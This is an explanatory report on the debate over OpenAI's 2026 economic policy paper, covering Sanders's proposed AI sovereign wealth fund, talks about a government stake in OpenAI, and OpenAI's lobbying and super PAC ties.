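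OpenAI had work to do if it hoped to win over Democrats. In January, Senator Elizabeth Warren had demanded details of its spending commitments and its appeal to the White House for taxpayer support (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Altman approached both parties. In early June he met Sanders privately for an hour, after making an overture that Cappelletti and Kim (2026) described as perhaps surprising. Semafor reported that his meetings that week would also include Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and the Democratic leaders of both chambers. OpenAI seems to have been preparing for either party to win rather than betting on the Democrats. Whichever party it wanted to please, that has no bearing on whether a wealth fund would work.

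### Free-market critics

Nicastro cited research from the libertarian Cato Institute linking higher corporate taxes to less research spending and fewer patents, and argued that taxing capital gains more heavily would discourage investment in startups. He also doubted that governments could be trusted with a wealth fund, since state and local pension plans have accumulated $1.48 trillion of debt. The comparison is imperfect, because pension plans get into trouble by promising fixed benefits and setting aside too little, whereas a wealth fund can pay out less after a bad year.

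The fullest attack from this side came in June, when Crews (2026) argued in *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, that the greatest danger is the entanglement of government and business. Crews rejected OpenAI's premise that market forces had proved insufficient. He thought they had never had a proper chance, because federal agencies already fund AI contractors, use their products and sometimes shield them from liability. He believed a richer society should need less welfare, and accused OpenAI of using AI to justify more of it. He mocked the proposal for care jobs as a "pedicure-and-backrub economy".

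Crews asked how often temporary social programs end. Some do, such as Extended Benefits, which switches off by formula and which critics say stops too soon. His concern about favoritism is harder to answer. Grants, partnerships and subsidies require officials to choose recipients, and large companies are better at getting chosen. Paul Nemitz, a retired European Commission official with very different politics, raised a related suspicion in Tech Policy Press that audits could become a barrier only rich companies can cross. Under OpenAI's proposal, audits would apply to only a few companies, which would protect small developers until one of them built a model powerful enough to compete.

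The practical reforms Crews proposed were overriding excessive state regulation and making sure data centers get enough power, both of which OpenAI has also asked for.

### Sharing wealth without sharing power

Critics on the left often accepted the benefits OpenAI described but asked who would have the power to secure them. Callinan pointed out that the word "union" appears once in the 13 pages, in the passage on pilots of a 32-hour workweek. He wrote that the original New Deal came from pressure by organized labor, while OpenAI's version treats citizens as recipients. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* describes how company guards shot steelworkers dead at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892, and how police killed ten strikers at Republic Steel in 1937. It argues that employers accepted the New Deal because workers had become strong enough to force it on them, and that workshops and email addresses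 will not produce another one.

The essay suggests that OpenAI did not mention unions because a proposal to unionize white-collar workers would have immediately lost the business community's support. That may well be true, but it also implies that OpenAI left out the institution most likely to make employers share their savings.

American unions had different priorities from OpenAI's. In the spring, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) urged lawmakers to protect workers from harms caused by employers' use of AI, including discrimination. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, told Semafor's Mueller in June that distributing returns from shares in AI companies had not "necessarily been our vision". She agreed that what matters is how companies make the money. She wanted unions to pursue state laws and make AI a leading issue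 in elections. Workers who win a say over AI may keep jobs that a dividend could only partly replace, though people outside unions might prefer the dividend.

*Hybrid Horizons* applied the argument about power to the AI industry. OpenAI said almost nothing about antitrust law or the few companies that control chips, cloud computing and data. The newsletter concluded that the paper carefully discusses how to share the harvest but talks "barely at all about who owns the farm". This criticism of the text is sound, because a wealth fund would pay people a share of a monopolist's profits without making the monopolist easier to challenge. The newsletter also praised the idea of offering AI in public libraries but complained that libraries would have no part in governing it.

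Foreign readers also found the paper very American. *Hybrid Horizons* pointed out that it relies almost entirely on US taxes, agencies and safety nets, while Australia was working out its own policies on AI and copyright. Callinan nonetheless found the paper useful in Ireland. The country's national AI strategy contains 90 actions but, he wrote, no meaningful framework for worker voice, so even OpenAI's single mention of unions was more than his government had managed.

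### The favorable case

Nathan Gardels advised readers to take anything from Big Tech "with a wary grain of silicon", but praised OpenAI's paper as more visionary and comprehensive than anything public policymakers had produced. He blamed an unimaginative political class for leaving such proposals to the companies causing the disruption, and wanted politicians to turn OpenAI's ideas into policies that served the general interest.

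The claim about breadth is plausible, since few politicians had put taxes, working hours, benefits, electricity and AI safety in one plan. But legislators had gone further on particular subjects. Takano's bill for a 32-hour week, for example, has detailed rules, while OpenAI suggested only pilots. Gardels was also already an advocate of universal basic capital, which is similar to the proposed wealth fund.

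The Searchlight Institute suggested that lawmakers treat the paper as a public commitment and hold OpenAI to it, an approach that does not depend on trusting the company. The institute was pleased that OpenAI had taken workers' fears about unemployment seriously. It also considered OpenAI on record as supporting a national fund for the power grid, which an institute fellow had proposed, and urged Congress to remember that.

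This approach works best where OpenAI used firm language. The company wrote that data centers "should" pay their own way on energy, so a senator can quote that sentence if OpenAI resists a higher electricity rate. On taxes, OpenAI described only what policymakers "could" do, so it can oppose any actual tax without contradicting itself. Lawmakers also need information, and Nemitz asked OpenAI to support compulsory disclosure of the energy and water that data centers use, because otherwise the public cannot tell whether they are covering their costs.

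Vincent's praise was the most original because he considered how the proposals could strengthen one another. He sees data as a source of bargaining power. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system that drafts discharge notes. The nurses who correct its mistakes produce a record of where it fails, and the vendor needs that record to improve the system. If nurses have a formal voice in how the hospital uses AI, they can bargain over the record. Training in AI would help them understand the record's value, and they could use audits to judge which vendors deserve their cooperation. Technology that traces the origin of AI output could also trace the data that went into a model and identify the people who contributed it.

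OpenAI did not make these connections itself, and Vincent's scheme depends on data rights that the paper does not propose. Employers usually control the data their staff produce at work, so the nurses would have little to bargain with unless a law or contract gave them rights over it. Still, his reading is a good answer to the complaint that the paper is only a list, because some of the proposals could achieve more together than separately.

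### What the critics asked OpenAI to do

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that industries under public attack have survived by giving something up. Oil companies in the North Sea, for instance, accepted a 78 percent Norwegian tax because they feared nationalization. By that standard, OpenAI's research grants and API credits are very little. The essay says OpenAI could act without waiting for Congress by committing to paying higher taxes, putting money or shares into a wealth fund, accepting separate electricity rates for its data centers, and restoring the limits on investors' profits that it removed in 2025.

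OpenAI had already made a partial commitment on electricity in its January pledge for the Stargate data centers, which the essay does not mention. OpenAI later discussed donating shares to the government. A commitment to pay more tax is less realistic than the essay suggests, because a company that volunteers alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. OpenAI could avoid that problem by publicly supporting a specific tax on the whole industry, which would be nearly as convincing.

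### Polls on the proposals

The polls below asked about ideas close to OpenAI's, not about the paper itself.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 3–8, 1,000 adults | Which AI policies should policymakers adopt? | 40% chose an AI tax that pays everyone a dividend, 37% free retraining, 36% easier unemployment benefits, 9% nothing |
| Verasight, June, 1,690 adults | Should AI companies have to transfer half their stock to a public fund? | 69% in favor; 64% when told that Sanders backed it |
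| Just Capital, summer 2026 | Should everyone receive a direct financial benefit from AI wealth? | 65% yes: 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans, 57% of independents |

The first row comes from Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). The second comes from The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* and InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). The third comes from Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*.

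The gap between 40 and 69 percent probably has more to do with how the questions were asked than with the policy. People asked about one attractive proposal alone can agree to it without giving anything up. In the first poll, respondents chose from a list, and no item reached half even though they could choose several. The 69 percent therefore does not show that most Americans would make a public fund a priority, or would still support it after hearing about its effects on investment and their own retirement savings.

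The polls also differ on cash payments. Just Capital found that a payment funded by a tax on AI profits was the first choice of almost every group, but the youngest adults leaned toward ownership stakes, retraining and AI safety. Fortune (2026) concluded from a Milken–Harris poll in May that workers wanted help with the transition and "not a check to sit it out". They supported wage insurance, free training at community colleges and advance notice of layoffs. These results are compatible, because someone can want both a share of AI's profits and a new job. OpenAI proposed versions of most of these policies, though not advance notice of layoffs.

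Attaching Sanders's name to the stock transfer lowered support for it by five points. None of these polls measured the effect of OpenAI's name, which could easily be larger because few people trust technology companies with AI. In the December survey, 69 percent agreed that a small group of private technology companies should not decide alone how AI develops.

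## From June 2026: talks about a government stake in AI companies

Some of OpenAI's critics had wanted it to give shares to the public, and in June 2026 politicians took up the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies, while OpenAI was discussing a much smaller donation of stock with the Trump administration. Both plans would put the shares into a public fund that pays citizens, but Sanders also wanted the fund to have power over the companies.

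### From June 1 to July 2

Altman had first pitched a government stake to the administration in early 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The idea attracted little public attention until Sanders made a rival proposal.

On June 1, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that he wanted the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted every American to own a piece of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Altman met privately with him just after this announcement, according to Cappelletti and Kim.

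President Trump backed the idea on June 5, telling reporters aboard Air Force One that public ownership "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and would "make 'em rich" (Axios, *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*, 2026). *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces his support partly to pressure from his own supporters. Steve Bannon's podcast had been attacking AI companies over jobs and copyright, and the White House had repeatedly turned away Republican bills to restrain the industry. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred giving people equity to giving them cash.

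Fortune (2026) reported that industry sources expected each company to donate a stake of 1 to 5 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that the two sides had been talking for over a year but had set no terms. Trump expected progress in the "very near future".

On July 2 the Financial Times reported a more specific plan, which Tom's Hardware summarizes. Altman had suggested that every leading American AI developer give 5 percent of its equity to a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. He had raised the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The newspaper's sources described the talks as conceptual and early-stage, and OpenAI declined to comment.

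### How a donation would work

It is unclear whose shares OpenAI would give away. If the company issued new ones, every existing owner's stake would shrink slightly, for example from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. The OpenAI Foundation could instead donate part of its own stake. Other investors would then lose nothing, but the Foundation would have less to spend on its charitable work.

The government's 5 percent stake would also shrink whenever OpenAI sold new shares to raise money. If the government had received the stake just before the $122 billion funding round in March, the round would have cut it to about 4.3 percent. The stake would still have been worth $36.5 billion, because the company would have gained the investors' cash.

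A stake of that size would bring almost no formal power at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints every director. That may suit both sides if the purpose is only to share profits, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped public ownership would give citizens a say in how OpenAI develops AI.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that the shares could go into Trump accounts, the children's investment accounts created by the 2025 tax law, instead of the fund paying citizens directly. Using these accounts would avoid the need to build a new system, but Congress would probably have to change the rules before the accounts could hold stock in an unlisted company.

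A deal would probably need an act of Congress. The administration acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by converting CHIPS Act grants into shares, but OpenAI has no similar grants to convert. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says no formal sovereign wealth fund exists and a president cannot create one by executive order. Even if the Treasury could accept the shares as a gift, the Constitution lets it pay out only money that Congress has appropriated.

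### Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders introduced his bill on June 18. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. In the spring, OpenAI was taking in that much about every three days. The bill counts only AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which the commerce secretary would adjust every year.

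Each company would owe half its equity within 90 days. If it paid in new shares, it would have to issue as many as it already had. If a company with 100 million shares issued only 50 million more, the public would own a third of it.

Each company would pay the tax only once, but every company that later reached $200 million in AI sales would owe it too. A startup with $190 million in sales would have a strong reason to stop growing, since its owners could lose half the business by adding a few more customers. A tax that rose gradually with size would avoid this.

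Companies that combine AI with other work would have to split up, also within 90 days. Leddy explains that the AI business could not own the rest of the company, be owned by it, lend to it, or share directors or officers with it. Google would have to separate its AI from the search and advertising businesses that use it, which would be very hard in three months. Microsoft would probably have to sell its OpenAI shares or move them into a separate AI company.

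Seven commissioners would run the fund. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, lists a chair, a vice chair and one member each for labor, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The president would choose them from a list from Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's financial health.

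The fund's shares would give the government power over the companies, unlike the small stake OpenAI discussed. Sanders first proposed in the New York Times that the government get a voting seat on each company's board, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported. By June 18 he wanted equal representation on the boards and the power to block harmful decisions, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *美参议员桑德斯* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Owning half of OpenAI's shares would not let the government appoint directors, because the Foundation holds that right, so a bill would also have to override it.

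| | Donation OpenAI discussed | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Leading US AI developers that agree to join | AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales |
| Public's share | 5% of each; earlier reports said 1–5% | 50% of each |
| Voting rights | Not settled | Voting shares and equal board representation |
| Management | Not settled | Seven commissioners |
| Payout | Modeled on Alaska's yearly dividend | 5% of the fund's value a year, for direct payments and services |
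| Act of Congress | Probably needed | Needed |

The summary calls the levy an excise tax, perhaps because the Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes on property among the states by population. Companies would almost certainly challenge that label in court. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

### What each American would receive

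At the spring valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI was worth about $125 per American and would pay each person $5 a year at a 4 percent payout. That seems too little to "make 'em rich".

Sanders's fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That is about $20,600 per person, which would pay about $820 a year at 4 percent or just over $1,000 at the bill's 5 percent.

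The table also includes the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in December.

| Public stake | Value | Per American | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $8.5 billion | $25 | $1 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $625 billion | $1,840 | $74 |
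| 5% of all the AI businesses in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| 50% of all those businesses | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |

Sanders's estimate implies that the AI businesses he would tax are worth a total of $14 trillion. Half of OpenAI, at its spring valuation, would have supplied only about 6 percent of the fund, so most of the money would have to come from other companies, presumably including AI chipmakers and data center owners. The estimate is uncertain because some AI businesses, such as Google's, have no market price of their own.

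The 5 percent payout to citizens would be difficult to combine with lasting control. The fund would start with only shares, and OpenAI, for one, is losing money and unlikely to pay dividends. If the fund had to sell 5 percent of its shares every year to make the payments, the public's stake would fall from 50 to about 30 percent in ten years, and the commissioners would lose the votes attached to those shares.

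Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would indeed have invested no money. But if the shares fell by half, so would the $1,000 payments, and any health care or housing program that depended on the fund would need money from somewhere else.

A public stake also resembles a tax on profits. The federal government already takes 21 percent of a profitable company's taxable income. If it also owned 5 percent of the company, it would have a claim on 5 percent of the remaining 79 percent, for a total of about 25 percent. A 50 percent stake would raise the total to about 60 percent. The main financial advantage of shares over a tax is that the government can sell them before the company makes a profit.

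### Does the public have a claim to the shares?

DeHaven objects that Sanders's bill departs from the model of Norway's and Alaska's funds, which started with resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI is built on collective knowledge, because companies trained their models on people's books, videos, songs and conversations. His office's summary quotes Altman making a similar point about humanity's "collective experience, knowledge" and learning.

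That is a reasonable argument for sharing the gains, but it does not naturally lead to an American fund with equal payments. Writers in Kenya and Brazil contributed to the training data too, but would get nothing. An American who wrote 20 books would get as much as one who never wrote anything. The case for Sanders's plan is stronger if it is based on need, because people who own no shares have the least protection if AI takes their jobs.

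The bill would certainly favor those people. Suppose a woman has $100,000 in a retirement fund, with 30 percent of it in AI businesses that owe the tax. Her fund would lose $15,000, while her share of the public fund would be worth $20,600, though she could not sell it. Someone with more than about $137,000 invested the same way would lose more than they gained. (Foreign shareholders would also bear part of the cost.)

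### When the owner is also the regulator

The federal government buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and it can also sue, prosecute or subsidize them. DeHaven argues that it could not remain neutral if it owned part of them. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to restrict one of the company's models.

This problem grows with the size of the stake. If a delayed release lowered OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4 billion, which is less than 0.1 percent of the government's yearly revenue. The money alone would hardly influence a safety decision, though politicians might not want to embarrass a company they had promoted as a partner of the public. If Sanders's fund fell by 10 percent, it would lose $700 billion, more than a year of corporate income tax, so the pressure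 to approve a profitable but risky model would be much greater.

Sanders would answer that ownership is meant to strengthen public control. His bill would let the commissioners block harmful decisions directly, and he said Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a bill to stop new AI infrastructure. But every payment from the fund would depend on the value of the companies he wanted to slow. If the commissioners blocked a new model to protect the public from its risks, they would also cut the public's dividend. Their duty to keep the fund financially sound would not determine which of these mattered more.

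A government stake would cause fewer problems if it were small and the companies' regulators never saw the fund's accounts. Congress could require the fund to hold non-voting shares and put it under an agency with no role in testing or approving models. These rules would not work for Sanders, who wants the fund to have voting rights in the companies.

### Was OpenAI buying favor?

News of the 5 percent plan came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman against releasing it without approval.

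An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win over the administration. Other investors thought it was a publicity stunt. The timing only partly supports this suspicion, because Altman had suggested a stake more than a year before the dispute over GPT-5.6. He may have believed in the idea and also found it useful when officials were holding up his product.

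Nvidia and AMD had already set a precedent for paying the government while seeking its permission when they agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from chips sold in China in exchange for export licenses. OpenAI negotiated with the administration over its models in private. Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks before going ahead with a release, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). If the government had owned shares in OpenAI at the time, outsiders could not have known whether the company had fixed a problem or officials had become more lenient because of the stake.

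Altman wrote in the Financial Times that week that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". He also proposed an American-led international forum to set standards for AI. Axios suggested this could let the government invest in AI companies without regulating them so heavily itself. The forum would help only if its decisions did not depend on the officials who managed the government's shares. A law that took the same percentage of shares from every company and made the criteria for approving models public would address the suspicion more directly.

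Including every leading lab in the fund would stop the government from favoring OpenAI over Google, but both might still have an advantage over startups outside it. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud computing network io.net, told Axios that a stake would give one AI company "a government stamp of approval" while smaller developers struggled to get chips.

### Would taxpayers have to rescue the companies?

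A gift of shares would not legally oblige the government to rescue OpenAI. If the company failed, the public would lose a stake it had received for free. But a government that has told people they own part of OpenAI may find it politically harder to let the company collapse. OpenAI's losses and data center commitments make a collapse more than a remote possibility.

A rescue would be hard to justify as protecting the public's savings if each person had $125 at stake, but many voters might demand one if the figure were $20,600. Sanders's bill would forbid the fund to bail out AI companies, but Congress could still lend them money from the general budget. A fund that quickly sold most of its AI shares and invested in the wider economy would reduce the pressure for a rescue, though it would miss further gains if the companies did well.

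The Intel deal shows that a government stake can make money. The administration took its shares for $8.9 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). By early July 2026, Intel's share price had risen nearly 400 percent, making the shares worth roughly $44 billion, slightly more than a 5 percent stake in OpenAI. But Axios notes that chip stocks had risen sharply across the board. One successful investment is also little evidence of how the government would behave after a bad one. And without a formal fund, Americans have no regular way to receive their share of the gain.

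### What investors would lose

An investor who paid $100 for OpenAI shares would have $95 worth after a 5 percent donation, or $50 worth if the government took half. To recover the loss, the company's value would have to rise by about 5 percent in the first case and double in the second. Investors would probably accept a small donation if they were confident that the government would not ask again.

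Sanders's tax would harm future investment even though it is called "one-time." A venture fund might put $100 million into each of ten AI startups. If nine fail and its stake in the tenth grows to $1.5 billion, the fund makes 50 percent on its $1 billion without the tax. If the tenth company must give up half its shares, the fund has only $750 million and loses 25 percent. After that loss, the investors might not fund the next ten companies, just as they might not after a heavy tax on windfall profits.

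Critics told The Center Square that Sanders's bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad, and one called the idea "nutty". The bill would keep taxing a company that moved its headquarters abroad if it still had mostly the same shareholders or was still run from the United States. OpenAI would therefore still be taxed if it moved to Ireland only on paper. The rule would be less effective against founders who started new companies in London or Singapore and ran them from there.

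Altman's plan would be much less of a deterrent and would raise much less money. If every business in Sanders's estimate gave 5 percent, the fund would pay each American about $82 a year.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

None of the companies that Altman wanted to include had publicly agreed to take part. Tom's Hardware reported in July that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would. OpenAI would be at a disadvantage if it gave away 5 percent and its rivals gave nothing. A company may also prefer to wait and let the others contribute. A law could solve this by requiring every company to contribute, but that would turn the donation into a tax.

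Anthropic had supported related ideas. Sanders's office cites its earlier suggestion of national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. A more recent Anthropic paper, which Axios quotes, argues for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before AI changed their incomes. Everyone would have an account, but people whose jobs are exposed to AI would get priority. This would direct more of the money to those at risk than Altman's equal stake for every citizen, although someone would have to decide which jobs are exposed.

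Supporting such accounts, or being open to higher taxes as Dario Amodei was in January, is a much smaller commitment than giving up 5 percent of Anthropic. A donated stake might also carry little influence. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's share structure gives public shareholders almost no control.

Google and Meta would lose more from giving up a flat 5 percent stake, relative to their AI businesses, than companies that only develop AI. If a company is worth $4 trillion and AI accounts for a quarter of that, the stake would be worth $200 billion, or 20 percent of its AI business. Google's and Meta's directors would also have trouble explaining such a large gift to ordinary shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors have more freedom to consider the public.

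Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has argued for "universal high income", which the federal government would pay by check. People would get money but no stake in xAI.

### OpenAI's listing and the state of the talks

OpenAI's plans to go public changed several times during the talks. In late June it was considering waiting until 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). In September it ruled out a 2026 listing and said it was putting safety first, according to *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026). Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026).

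Safety may have been a real reason for the delay, but it was probably not the only one. OpenAI had considered waiting for a better price months earlier, and investors were then less eager than it had hoped. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation and cut the amount it wanted to raise from $30 billion in September to no more than $20 billion by December 1, but had still not completed the round. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* reported that it had raised about $11 billion and put its operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. Anthropic had gone public by November 20.

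These difficulties make a donation more awkward for OpenAI. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5 percent of the company would be worth $62.5 billion, about three times what it is trying to raise. Investors who already hesitate at that valuation would have to accept that the government might get that stake for nothing. An agreement before the listing would at least let new shareholders know about the stake when they decide what to pay. A listing would also force OpenAI to publish its accounts and give the public's shares a market price, making it easier for a fund to value them and sell some.

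OpenAI and the administration had not announced an agreement by early December, and the reports from early July remain the most detailed account of their talks. The size of the stake, the voting rights and how citizens would be paid were still unsettled. Congress had not passed Sanders's bill or authorized a fund that could receive OpenAI's shares.

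## OpenAI's lobbying and political money through the November 2026 elections

Altman's talks about a government stake were one of several ways people at OpenAI tried to influence policy. The company also lobbied Congress and federal agencies, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to political groups. One of them, the super PAC Leading the Future, spent millions against a politician who had written the kind of safety law that OpenAI later favored in its paper.

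OpenAI, its executives and the super PAC Leading the Future sometimes wanted different things. OpenAI's lobbying moved toward the paper's safety proposals during 2026, while Leading the Future worked against them at least until the summer. There is little sign that either did much to advance the paper's proposals on taxes, safety nets or a shorter working week.

### What OpenAI lobbied for

OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $560,000 a year earlier (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). It spent $1.2 million, a company record, in the second quarter, when it published the paper (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second (POGO, *Boom in Major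 AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).

Federal law requires companies to disclose the subjects they lobby on, but not which side they take. Axios lists OpenAI's subjects as copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure, with privacy added in the second quarter. Infrastructure and cybersecurity overlap with the paper. A wealth fund, capital taxes and unemployment insurance are not on the list, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't lobby on them, because a short news report can leave out smaller items in a filing. People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying also don't have to register as lobbyists, so a chief executive's meetings may never be disclosed.

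Altman raised the 5 percent plan in meetings with the president and two cabinet secretaries, which is the clearest case of OpenAI pressing officials on one of the paper's economic ideas. No comparable effort on taxes or safety nets has become public.

In the spring, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees objected, and within weeks OpenAI dropped the bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stricter one that requires yearly audits, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. In September, Lehane told reporters that the company was backing two bipartisan bills that would force AI labs to accept independent audits, according to Yildirim (2026), *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. The April paper had only suggested preparing for audits at some future point,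 so by September OpenAI was asking for more.

### Brockman's donations

OpenAI said on June 1 that it had given no money to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. Its statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) nevertheless names OpenAI among the companies and people who together gave over $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that can keep their donors secret. That total includes personal gifts from executives, which may explain the difference.

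Brockman and his wife, Anna, promised $50 million to Leading the Future and paid $25 million of it. The couple had no history of political giving "anywhere near this scale", according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, and was its largest donor of 2025, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The two payments total $50 million, compared with the just under $3 million that OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025, according to Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

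The June 1 statement describes the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and legally it was, since the money was theirs. But Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and signed the White House Accord on its behalf, so a legislator might understandably take his views as the company's.

Many OpenAI employees disliked the connection. Transformer reported that some pressed Lehane to clarify it at a tense meeting in May. In June Brockman told colleagues on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times reported on September 30 that he would not pay the remaining $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits pressure from the staff. Some of them had also given more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, according to Yildirim.

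### Leading the Future and Chris Lehane

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million on politicians friendly to the AI industry. It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies in both parties and intimidate opponents. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. It also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

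Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million and started 2026 with $49.6 million in hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that opposes the super PAC, put the Brockmans' share at about a third of the $75 million raised. Leading the Future then reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), and an aide to the Democratic donor Ron Conway, one of its backers, said Conway regretted giving at all.

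Leading the Future's spending is harder to trace. The group sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's reporting. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

OpenAI's influence over Leading the Future is disputed. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane was part of the "initial conversations" in 2025 about a push for industry-friendly policies. OpenAI admits that the group's founders consulted him but says he has no current involvement. People in AI policy circles also believe that Lehane picked Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. The Tech Oversight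 Project calls the group Lehane's "brainchild", but nobody has established that.

Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer by text message on May 3 that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat, not him. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffat and Vlasto made every decision. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

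Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Public filings would show a company donation to the super PAC, but not one to the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI itself gave money.

Transformer also noticed that the group's positions changed with OpenAI's. Shortly after OpenAI endorsed SB 315, Build American AI endorsed it too, and Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's influence could explain these changes, but SB 315 had already passed the legislature when Build American AI endorsed it, and any group worried about public opinion had reason to soften its message. Andreessen's firm, another major influence on the group, kept arguing against state AI laws.

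Even if OpenAI steered Leading the Future, that was probably legal. A super PAC may not coordinate its spending with candidates, but it can freely consult its donors and their employers. The dispute is about whether OpenAI was honest with the public and its staff.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former data scientist at the software company Palantir, was the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier models. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to win the seat. Leading the Future made him its first major target. Some of its advertisements attacked his time at Palantir, which works for the immigration authorities, and not his AI law. (One of Palantir's founders, Joe Lonsdale, is among the super PAC's backers.)

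Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to put the total for both sides at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of the two networks' spending in that year's primaries. If Leading the Future drew on its donors' money in proportion to what each gave, about $2.7 million of its spending against Bores came from the Brockmans.

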